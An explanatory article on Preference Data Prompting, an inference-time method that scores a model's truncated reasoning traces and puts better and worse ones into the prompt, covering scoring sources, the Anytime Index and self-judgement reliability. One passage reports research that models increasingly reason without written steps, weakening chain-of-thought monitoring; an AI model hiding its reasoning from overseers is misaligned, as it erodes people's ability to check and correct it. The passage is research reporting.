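# Inference-time self-improvement from a language model's own preference comparisons

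## What the method is and the ideas it builds on

Preference Data Prompting (PDP) is a method for improving a language model's answers without retraining it. The model attempts the same question many times, a scoring step separates the better attempts from the worse, and a few of each then go into the prompt as examples for new questions. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), from Columbia University and Oracle, introduced PDP in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, which came out in January 2026 and appeared that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

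A trip-planning question might have ten constraints, covering how many days to spend in each city, which dates have fixed events, and which cities have direct flights between them. The model attempts the question many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program stops each attempt after 100 tokens (about 75 words) and prompts the model for its best itinerary based on its reasoning so far. One attempt leads to a plan that meets 8 of the 10 constraints, and another leads to a plan that meets 2. Both pieces of unfinished reasoning go into a new prompt, the first labelled as good reasoning with a score of 80% and the second as poor reasoning with a score of 20%. The prompt ends with a new trip to plan and an instruction to reason in the good way. These figures are from the prompt template that Zhang and colleagues published.

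A pair from an actual run, with OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B, is more lopsided. The task is to plan a trip to six cities in 18 days, with required stays that add up to 23. This is possible because a travel day counts for both the city left and the city reached, so the five flights bring the total down to 18. One order that works is Tallinn, Prague, Budapest, Bucharest, Dublin, Split. The better attempt added up the days, got 23 and began to check whether stays could overlap. The worse one found that the traveller had to be in Bucharest until day 10 and in Dublin from day 10, and treated this as a contradiction. The better attempt led to an itinerary that met every constraint, while the other itinerary met none. Even the better attempt had no route yet when it was cut off, so its score partly reflects what the model did afterwards.

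### How the pieces fit together

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and researchers call it sampling when they ask repeatedly to collect them. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20%. Two of three sampled answers reach the right total, $108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96. PDP depends on this variation, because if all of a model's attempts at a question earned the same score, there would be nothing to contrast.

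The text a model writes on the way to its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such traces by putting a few worked solutions before the question. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing an example that gave only the answer, but wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 after seeing one that showed its steps. To test whether the extra length alone helped, they also had models write a row of dots in place of the steps. The models did about as well as when they answered straight away, so the content of the steps seems to matter, at least for arithmetic and the models of 2022. That gives some reason to hope that showing a model better steps would help further.

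Worked solutions of this kind are in-context examples. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which tokens it is likely to produce. An in-context example leaves the weights unchanged and affects the model's output only while it is in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that such examples can improve the answers of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

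Each in-context example in PDP is a preference pair, whereas an ordinary example shows only a good answer. The pair contains two traces for the same question, one marked better and the other worse. Both are cut at the same token budget, because a longer trace might lead to a better plan simply by having got further. For trip planning, the prompt holds eight pairs, one for each budget (or checkpoint) from 100 to 800 tokens.

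All this happens at "inference time", meaning while a finished model is in use rather than in training. Zhang and colleagues make the pairs by sampling and comparing only once for each combination of model and task, using a handful of example questions. Every later query gets the same pairs, and the model learns nothing from one query to the next.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample and score. The model writes many traces for each example question. A program cuts them at the checkpoints, obtains an answer from every cut trace and scores it.
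2. Judge which traces are better. In PDP the scores settle this, and the two traces furthest apart at each checkpoint become the pair. Where nobody can score the answers, the model would have to give the verdict itself, and this becomes the hard step.
3. Build the prompt, with the pairs first and the new question last.
4. Test the model on fresh questions, with the pairs and without. One of the measures here is the Anytime Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards good answers that come early; averaged over three benchmarks, it rose for all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tried.

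### Where the ideas come from

Long before language models, computer scientists studied how to stop a computation early and how useful the resulting answer would be. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and some leave the robot much less time than others. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a procedure that gives no answer until it finishes is poorly suited to the task. Dean and Boddy wanted what they called anytime algorithms, which one can stop at any moment and still get an answer, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way over time. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed how to control systems built from several of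 these algorithms, in domains where computing the best answer is infeasible or not worthwhile.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to language models, measuring the budget in tokens instead of seconds. A half-written trace usually contains no answer, so one has to stop the model and prompt it again to get one. More reasoning also doesn't reliably help. GPT-4o's trip plans got slightly worse at the larger budgets, partly because the model went back and changed valid plans. Dean and Boddy's definition of an anytime algorithm includes steady improvement, but with a language model one has to check for it, and PDP is an attempt to produce it.

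The idea that a model might improve by working on its own outputs developed in 2022 and 2023. Huang and colleagues had a Google model with 540 billion weights write 32 traces for each training question. They treated the most common final answer as correct and trained the model on the traces that led to it. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with majority voting at test time in both cases. When the most common answer was wrong, few traces tended to support it, so few bad traces entered the training data. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it for up to four rounds, without changing its weights.

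Much of the later work moved toward training. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) describes a family of methods that build gains first seen at inference time into the weights, by training models to prefer the outputs they rated highly themselves. PDP instead leaves the preference data it produces in the prompt, although such data is normally used for training. The same pairs could also be used for Direct Preference Optimization, which changes the weights to make preferred responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues name this as a possible next step.

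Preference data itself comes from work with human judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots for goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as doing a backflip. They showed people two clips of a second or two each and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a numerical score, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as the backflip. To get from choices to scores, Christiano and colleagues assumed that each clip has a hidden value r, the sum of the rewards along it, and that

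P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Two clips of equal value are then each chosen half the time, and a clip whose value is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time. A neural network learns the values that best explain the recorded choices. PDP does not need to learn values this way because it starts with scores and derives the preferences from them.

### Two meanings of "without human labels"

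To collect human labels for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked outputs. The ranking data included about 33,000 prompts. Evaluators preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many. But hiring people to do this work is expensive, so a method that doesn't need them is appealing. Zhang and colleagues describe PDP as working "without human supervision".

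PDP doesn't need a person to look at two outputs and say which is better. As tested, though, it still relies on outside checks rather than only on the model's opinion of its own work. A rule-based program counts the constraints that each trip plan satisfies, and the score on the maths and science questions depends on whether the answer matches the official one. Zhang and colleagues write that the model itself evaluates the traces, which is hard to accept as it stands, because the model writes the traces and answers but something else grades them.

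In some of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a "synthetic oracle", a program that compared two clips by looking up which had earned more reward in the task. Its preferences were always correct by the task's own standard, even though no person expressed them. PDP's pairs are of the same kind, except that its checker can make mistakes.

Some methods combine human and model labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels with model-generated ones for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles that guided the model.

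In earlier work, results depended heavily on whether the model had an outside check on its answers. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, but on maths the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT had trouble finding its errors, and in 94% of cases its feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source could flag a wrong answer, the gain rose to 5% or more. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports a sharper contrast in tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Self-correction improved results when the loop used the correct label to decide when to stop, which also kept the model from changing answers that were already right. Without the labels, accuracy fell for every model on every benchmark. Those models are old, and newer ones may well catch more of their own mistakes, but a gain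 made with an outside check is still weak evidence about what a model could do without one.

The stricter version could still work. Huang and colleagues' majority vote worked without known answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) reports gains in arithmetic, algebra and coding from a model that generates its own problems, using either agreement among its answers or external verification as the signal. It also warns that models without any external grounding can reinforce their own errors.

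PDP needs an outside check only while the pairs are being made, so a new question needs no known answer. Zhang and colleagues made their pairs from five example questions for trip planning, five for the maths benchmark and 30 for the science one. That is a modest requirement for anyone who has a few checkable examples. Someone who wants help with essays or legal drafting may have none and would have to let the model judge its own traces, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

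## Sampling reasoning traces and scoring them at fixed budgets

PDP relies on its outside check at the start, when a program scores the traces that may become preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this for three benchmarks. NaturalPlan provides the trip-planning questions. AIME 2024 has problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

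### From full traces to preference pairs

The model first writes complete traces, without being told that a program will cut them later. It writes 64 traces of up to 4,096 tokens for each trip-planning example, and 32 of up to 16,384 tokens for each maths or science example. The program then cuts each trace at checkpoints every 100 tokens, from 100 to 800 for trip planning and from 200 to 1,600 for the maths and science benchmarks. At each checkpoint, it asks the model for an answer and scores it. Trip plans can earn partial credit, while maths and science answers score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The pair with the largest gap in scores goes into the prompt.

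One trip-planning trace therefore gets eight scores. The five example trips yield 320 traces and 2,560 answers to score, and the 30 science examples yield 960 traces and 14,400 answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 8 to 16 traces per question could be enough when compute is limited, but they report no results for smaller numbers. When they tested the finished prompts, they sampled only three traces per question.

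Cutting one trace at several lengths isolates the effect of extra reasoning better than writing a new trace for each budget. If the same trace scores differently at 300 and 400 tokens, the difference comes from the extra 100 tokens or from chance in the answer. A new 400-token trace might score higher only because it happened to start well. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses the same procedure for this reason, with cuts between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens.

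The program forms each preference pair from different traces of the same length. Suppose it instead paired an 800-token trace that led to a 90% plan with a 100-token trace that led to a 40% plan. The first 100 tokens of the long trace might be no better than the short one. The main lesson of the pair would be to write more, which doesn't help a model limited to 100 tokens.

The pair that Zhang and colleagues print for the 100-token checkpoint, from the six-city trip, doesn't follow this rule. The better trace has 96 words and the worse one has 159, too many to fit into 100 tokens. The longer trace lost, so the extra text did not win the comparison. Either the program did not cut every trace exactly, or the printed example differs from what went into the prompt.

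The traces also have to differ from one another, but Zhang and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 and a top-k of 1, which should make the model write nearly the same trace all 64 times. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. At 0.7, two possible next tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% shift to about 64% and 36%, so both still come up often. Top-k restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, so with k set to 1 the model always picks the most likely token and the temperature has no effect. The published pairs contain traces that clearly differ, so the top-k setting can't have applied to them as written. It may be a misprint, or the services that ran the models may have ignored it. A replication would need top-k set much higher or switched off.

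### What happens after the cut

A checkpoint limits the length of the trace, but the model can keep working on the problem while it writes its answer. In the trip-planning experiments, the solution could be up to 4,096 tokens long, about 40 times the length of a 100-token trace. Even with some of those tokens spent on the itinerary itself, the model has room to solve most of the problem after the trace is cut off. A high score at 100 tokens could therefore come from a good trace or from work done while writing the answer.

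Other researchers have set tighter limits. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model to reason well at any budget and capped its answers at 128 tokens. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, cut short the traces of seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They switched reasoning off for five of the models and allowed 48 tokens for the answer, while the other two had to answer within 4 tokens. Limits like these suit multiple-choice questions, but 48 tokens is too few for a longer answer such as an itinerary.

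The score also depends on which model reads the trace. Wang and colleagues gave the same unfinished traces to Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options without writing any text. With a limit of 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the original models were right 71.7% of the time on average, and Jev 75.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, which is also in the PDP tests, the figures were 59.9% and 70.2%. Part of the gap may come from how the models were asked, since it averaged 7.2 points for the two models with the 4-token limit, including GPT-OSS-120B, and 2.9 points for the other five. Jev also did well from the question alone, so some of its right answers probably depended little on the trace. Still, a low score may mean that the model made poor use of a sound trace.

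PDP uses the same model to write the trace and to answer from it, which makes sense if that model will later do both. The scores then measure how useful a trace is to that model more directly than they measure whether the reasoning is correct.

### The Anytime Index

Scoring the traces at every checkpoint produces a curve of quality against budget. Zhang and colleagues summarise the curve in a single number, the Anytime Index:

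Anytime Index = Σ ½ (Q\*ₜ + Q\*ₜ₊₁) × (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / ((b_T − b₁) × Q_max)

The sum runs over each pair of neighbouring budgets. Here bₜ is the budget at checkpoint t, and T is the number of checkpoints. Q\*ₜ is the best score at any budget up to bₜ, and Q_max is the highest score available. The numerator is the area under the curve, and the denominator is the area under a curve that stays at Q_max throughout.

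For example, a model might score 0.5, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 at budgets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, with a Q_max of 0.9. Its average scores over the three intervals are 0.65, 0.825 and 0.875. Each interval is 100 tokens wide, so the areas are 65, 82.5 and 87.5, which add up to 235. The largest possible area is 300 × 0.9 = 270, so the index is 235/270, or about 0.87. A second model scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 at the same budgets. Its areas are 35, 50 and 75, for a total of 160 and an index of about 0.59. Both models end at 0.9, but the first has a much higher index because it gives good answers sooner, which matters to someone who doesn't know when they will have to stop the model.

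The choice of Q_max affects these numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the upper bound across all methods, which could mean a perfect score or the best score that any method achieved. Their published figures only fit a value close to 1. Grok-3 with ordinary prompting has an average score of 63.5% on GPQA and an Anytime Index of 63.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Dividing by Grok-3's own best final score of about 70% would give an index of around 90. With a Q_max of 1, the two models in the earlier example would get 0.78 and 0.53.

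The running maximum is harder to justify. A third model might score 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, getting worse after 200 tokens. The running maximum replaces these scores with 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an index of 250/270, or about 0.93. This is higher than the first model's index, even though the third model's score falls by more than half from its peak. With the raw scores, its index would be 0.72.

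In the published results, GPT-OSS-120B with ordinary prompting has a final AIME score of 32.0% but an average over all budgets of 43.9%, so it must have done better at some earlier checkpoint. Its Anytime Index is 54.4, but it could not have been above about 46 if Zhang and colleagues had used the raw scores with a Q_max of 1. The running maximum can also understate PDP's benefit. On GPQA, PDP raised the same model's average score by 14.7 points but its Anytime Index by only 2.4, because the index excludes most of the decline under ordinary prompting.

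A running maximum makes sense for some anytime algorithms. A program that searches for the shortest delivery route can measure every route it finds, keep the best one and return it when someone stops the search. When a language model answers a new question, nobody has the scores, so the user can't tell that the answer at 200 tokens was better than the one at 400. A user might learn from past tests that 200 tokens is usually the best place to stop. The index would be fairly accurate for that user, but not for someone who lets the model use its whole budget. A running maximum over noisy scores also tends to be too high, because a lucky result at one checkpoint carries over to all the later ones.

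Qi and colleagues averaged the raw scores over the budgets, so a fall in quality lowers the model's average. They point out that scores should rise steadily if the model always extracts the best available answer from its trace. This assumption can fail, as it did when GPT-4o's trip plans got worse with more reasoning. Readers of PDP's results should look at the average and final scores as well as the index.

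### Where the scores come from

With PDP's rule checker and official answers, people don't have to rank traces, but people had to supply both. Experts wrote and validated the GPQA questions, the contest's organisers set the AIME answers, and a programmer had to decide what counts as meeting a travel constraint. This takes less human work because people supervise questions instead of traces. One official GPQA answer is enough to mark 32 traces at 15 checkpoints, which makes 480 scores.

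The trip checker tests each plan against constraints such as the number of cities, the total length of the trip and the days in each city. Zhang and colleagues preferred this to comparing each plan with NaturalPlan's reference itinerary, because many trips have several valid routes and an exact comparison would give zero to all but one of them. Checking constraints also allows partial credit, so a plan's score can rise from 6 constraints out of 10 to 8 as the reasoning gets longer.

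To validate the checker, they ran it on 100 itineraries from GPT-4.1, and two of the lead authors reviewed the results together. The checker got both the score and the list of satisfied constraints exactly right in 95 cases. The other five had what they call minor discrepancies, such as a misread constraint. A sample this size is consistent with a true rate of about 89% to 98%, and the two reviewers could see the checker's results while making their own judgments. That accuracy is good enough for average scores, but choosing pairs is more demanding. At a 5% error rate, about 16 of the 320 plans at each checkpoint would have some marking error. PDP looks for the widest gap, so it is more likely to select a plan whose score an error has pushed to the top or the bottom.

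Someone with a different task might have to get the scores elsewhere:

| Source of the score | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | Requirements that a program can test | It misreads a requirement or ignores qualities that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Known answers | Questions with an official answer | The official answer is wrong, or the model reaches the right one by luck |
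| Majority vote | Many attempts, and answers that a program can match | The most common answer is wrong |
| Token-probability confidence | Access to the probabilities the model gives its tokens | The model is confident and wrong |
| Separate reward model | A second model that someone has trained on preferences or scores | It misjudges text unlike its training data, or rewards style over substance |

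Even official answers are sometimes wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged questions on which their models agreed with one another but disagreed with the official answer, and checked three from GPQA-Diamond by hand. They found independent evidence that the official answer to one was wrong, and that another question was ambiguous. They warn that such disagreement does not prove an official answer wrong, since all the models may share the same gap in knowledge.

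A majority vote needs no outside check, but its errors can reverse a preference pair. Suppose 14 of 32 traces lead to the same wrong answer, 10 lead to the right one, and the other 8 are spread across other answers. The vote would mark the 14 wrong traces as preferred and the 10 right ones as rejected. Early checkpoints make this more likely, because a trace may have made no progress after 200 tokens, and the vote then mostly counts guesses. Voting also doesn't suit trip planning, where two good plans can be completely different.

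Confidence is hard to use with some commercial services because they return text without token probabilities. It also misleads on hard questions. Wang and colleagues tried rules that ended the reasoning when Jev's confidence and similar signals suggested that its answer was ready. On GPQA-Diamond, these early stops lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the same budgets and no early stops. That loss is small for a rule that saves money, but a confident wrong answer does more harm when the model uses it as an example of good reasoning.

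Votes and confidence both come from the model itself, so they tend to miss the same errors it does. A reward model can miss different errors, but it requires training first.

### When a right answer hides bad reasoning

Scoring a trace by its answer takes little compute, but it can reward reasoning that contributed nothing to the answer. If a model can't solve a GPQA question and picks one of the four options at random, about 8 of its 32 traces will end in the right answer. The chance that none will is roughly 1 in 10,000. PDP would therefore almost certainly find a preferred and a rejected trace for this question, although neither is better.

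The problem remains when the model can sometimes solve the question. Suppose it works out the answer in 8 of the 32 traces and guesses in the other 24. Six of the guesses should be right, so 6 of the 14 successful traces, or 43%, would have succeeded by luck. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, so 32 random guesses have only about a 3% chance of including the right one.

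The GPQA pair that Zhang and colleagues print looks like a case of this. The question describes two liquids that react over hot platinum to give two others. Adding hydrogen to either mixture produces only one substance, which is also in the second mixture and is 14.28% hydrogen by mass. The task is to count the hydrogen atoms in the two original molecules, and the options are 18, 22, 16 and 12. The percentage fits cyclohexane, C₆H₁₂. The other liquid in the second mixture has to be benzene, C₆H₆, which becomes cyclohexane when it takes up hydrogen and, as another clue requires, does not decolorize bromine water. Together they have 18 hydrogen atoms. The reaction only moves hydrogen from one molecule to the other, so the original pair must also have 18.

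In the preferred trace, cut off at the 800-token checkpoint, the model identifies cyclohexane but considers and rejects benzene. It arrives at a total of 20, which is not an option, and the trace breaks off at "likely 22? maybe". Nothing in the trace leads to the correct answer, 18, yet it received full marks, so the model must have either guessed or worked out the answer after the cut. In the rejected trace, the model also identifies cyclohexane and fails to find benzene, but drifts towards 16. A chemistry teacher would probably give the two traces about the same mark, but the PDP prompt presents the preferred one as an example of good reasoning and the other as poor reasoning. The prompt leaves out the answers that the traces led to, so nothing corrects the suggestion of 22.

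The printed AIME pair is much better. The problem is to find the smallest number base in which more than ten two-digit numbers have a certain property. In the preferred trace, at 1,200 tokens, the model reduces the property to a divisibility condition and shows that the base minus 1 must have at least four different prime factors. The smallest such number is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, so the base is 211, which is correct. In the rejected trace, the model tries small cases without a plan and considers 7 and 10 as possible bases. Here the score reflects a real difference in reasoning, partly because 211 is hard to guess.

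Scores of 0 or 1 also undermine the rule of choosing the pair with the largest gap, because every right answer beats every wrong one by exactly 1. A question with 8 right and 24 wrong traces has 192 pairs tied for the largest gap, and 30 such questions would have 5,760 at each checkpoint. Some would resemble the AIME pair and others the GPQA pair. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose among them, and the choice could matter a good deal when the prompt has room for only one pair per checkpoint. Ties are less of a problem in trip planning because its scores are finer, although many plans may still tie at 100%.

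One remedy is to sample several answers from the same cut trace. Qi and colleagues did this during training, with four answers at each budget, and note that it adds little computation because answers are much shorter than traces. The score can then be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four answers right. However, a model may lean towards the same option every time, so it would also make sense to shuffle the options between attempts.

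### Hidden and unwritten reasoning

The procedure needs the text of the trace, which many commercial models do not show. Some return only a summary of their reasoning, and others return only the answer. Wang and colleagues could count the hidden reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but all seven models whose traces they cut displayed them. A user can ask a closed model to write out its steps in the visible answer. But if the model has already done hidden reasoning, those steps may be an explanation of a finished solution, and cutting them at 100 tokens would not limit that reasoning.

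Models also do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

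AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. A model like GPT-6 Astra could probably answer many of them without a reasoning trace, and its score after 200 tokens would then reveal very little about those tokens. The models in the PDP tests are older and presumably worse at answering without a trace. But the problem is likely to grow, because Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their underlying training makes them better at predicting text.

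Testing whether a trace helped requires a budget of zero, where the model answers from the question alone. Zhang and colleagues' checkpoints start at 100 or 200 tokens, so their results lack this baseline. Wang and colleagues included it, and the models were right 53.4% of the time with no reasoning, 65.5% with a limit of 500 tokens and 76.9% when the reasoning wasn't cut short. The first 500 tokens therefore added about 12 points.

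That gain is net of the answers that the trace turned from right to wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna answer each question alone and then again after reading part of another model's trace. The first tenth of the trace turned 10.2% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.4% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 2.8 points. By the end of the trace, the figures were 24.2% and 5.1%. When traces are cut early, much of the difference between "good" and "bad" ones may therefore be chance.

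PDP's science checkpoints are fairly early by this measure. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B at its high reasoning setting wrote a median of 4,005 tokens on GPQA-Diamond. PDP's first science checkpoint, at 200 tokens, would be 5% of the way through a trace of that length, and its last, at 1,600, would be 40% through. On GPQA-Diamond, Jev gained nothing from the first tenth of a trace and 10.9 points from a complete one. The early checkpoints would be more informative with easier questions and shorter traces.

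A zero-token baseline would also improve the choice of pairs. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time with no trace, about 19 of its 32 traces will lead to the right answer even if none of them helps. A program could skip such questions and look for ones that the model usually gets wrong without a trace but answers correctly several times in a row after reading a particular trace.

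## How reliably a model ranks its own reasoning

Without an outside check, PDP would depend on the model's own judgement of which of its traces is better. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from a related task, in which a model answers a question many times and then picks one answer to return.

### The discouraging result of 2024

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, asked whether language models are better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. They tested 14 models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Each model wrote several answers to a question. The researchers then compared the score of a randomly picked answer with the score of the one the model chose after reading them all. If three of four answers are right, a random pick is right 75% of the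 time, so a model that can judge its own work should pick a right answer more often than that.

The models rarely scored higher by choosing among their own answers than by picking one at random. Choosing lowered the average score by 0.76 percentage points on maths and 0.99 on trivia. Among more than 50 combinations of model and task, only two gains were statistically significant, both small and both on trivia (3.2 and 2.1 points). GPT-4 Turbo's maths score rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, while the smallest Llama 2 model's trivia score fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Giving the Llama 2 models more examples of good judging, or examples with written explanations, made little difference.

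PDP only needs to put one good trace and one bad one in the right order, which is easier than finding the single best of 64 traces. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about methods that train on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a large set. When they made the wrong answers more obviously wrong, for instance by replacing them with answers to other trivia questions, the models chose much better.

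Even in 2024, the strongest models usually gained a little from choosing among their own answers. Newer models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict, and researchers now collect many verdicts on each answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues collected only one.

### Rating solutions alone or side by side

A model can judge solutions pointwise, rating one at a time, or pairwise, seeing two together. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on programming and maths problems, with each model rating its own solutions from 1 to 10.

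Models picked correct solutions more often when they compared solutions in pairs (pairwise judging) than when they rated each one separately (pointwise judging). On a set of programming-contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 solutions to each and picked a correct one for 66.1% of the problems with pointwise judging and 73.3% with pairwise. On 300 real bug reports from Python projects, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 26.3% with its first attempt, 28.3% when it chose among eight attempts pointwise and 33.3% when it chose pairwise. The pairwise method could use more model calls in some of these comparisons, but it also did better with equal numbers of calls. With 64 calls per problem, including the calls to write the solutions, a small Qwen model averaged about 33% on code with pointwise judging and 45% with pairwise.

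Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to isolated scores having no common scale. In the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their hidden values. Adding 5 to both values leaves that chance unchanged, so comparisons can show that A is better than B but not that A deserves an 8. A model that scores a solution by itself therefore has no fixed standard for an 8 and may apply a different one each time.

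The examples are more convincing than that argument, which doesn't prove that a model couldn't learn a consistent scale. On one programming problem, only 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but the model gave 12 of them the maximum score of 10, so at least eight wrong solutions tied for the top score. The solution it selected worked on the sample inputs but was too slow for large ones. When the model compared solutions side by side, it identified some that used a faster method and picked a correct one. On another problem, the only correct solution got a pointwise score of 8 out of 10 while a wrong one got 10, but the correct solution won its pairwise comparisons.

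The compute needed to compare every pair grows quickly with the number of solutions. Sixteen solutions make 120 pairs, and 64 make 2,016. Singh and colleagues instead run a tournament like those in chess. The early rounds give every solution a minimum number of comparisons. Later rounds pair solutions with similar scores, because close contests are more informative than lopsided ones.

Each comparison yields two ratings, rᵢ and rⱼ, and the gap between them sets how much the result counts:

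wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ)

Here τ is a small minimum weight, so that even near-ties count. A solution's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie worth half a win. Suppose a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss 1/9, so the solution's score is 6/7, or about 0.86. Without weights it would be 0.5.

The largest gains came on hard problems. GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.2% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with a single attempt, and 63.9% with 16 attempts and 48 comparisons. This gain of 23.7 points comes from sampling and pairwise judging together, because a single attempt involves no selection. On easy problems, single attempts already succeeded 99.3% of the time.

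### What repetition can and cannot fix

If a model's verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, it seems natural to ask several times and average. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, worked out when this helps. They looked at pairs with one right and one wrong solution. The model misranks a pair if it scores the wrong solution at least as high as the right one. If p is the chance that this happens, then

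p = p² + p(1 − p).

If p is the probability that the model's verdict is wrong, p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Variance is greatest when p is 0.5, where the model is as likely to be right as wrong. It is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. Squared bias is zero only when the model is always right.

A majority vote over three independent verdicts misranks the pair if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p) + p³:

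| Chance of misranking, p | Squared bias | Variance | Chance after a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.784 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.972 |

Voting over repeated comparisons reinforces the model's usual ranking of a pair. This reduces errors on pairs the model usually ranks correctly and increases them on pairs it usually gets wrong. As long as most pairs are ones it usually ranks correctly, the average error falls, but it can't fall below the share of pairs the model usually gets wrong.

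Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, write 128 solutions to each of a set of maths, programming and puzzle problems. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles each problem's solutions into groups of four and has the model that wrote them rate the solutions in each group together. It then reshuffles the solutions, repeats the rating, and averages each solution's ratings.

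More rounds made the rankings more stable, but accuracy levelled off. The accuracy of the model's final choice averaged 14.3 percentage points below pass@128, the chance that at least one of the 128 solutions is correct. Between 10 and 20 rounds, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining error, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that it would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. That estimate extrapolates a fitted curve well past the data, but even on the measured figures, further repetition would gain little.

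A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the same limitation. It made eight attempts at each task in a command-line benchmark, then compared summaries of the attempts. The success rate of the attempts it chose levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

These gaps probably understate how well self-judgement would work for PDP. A problem counts towards pass@128 even if only one of its 128 solutions is correct, and the model then has to find that one among 127 wrong ones. PDP can leave out such problems and use ones where good and bad traces are both common.

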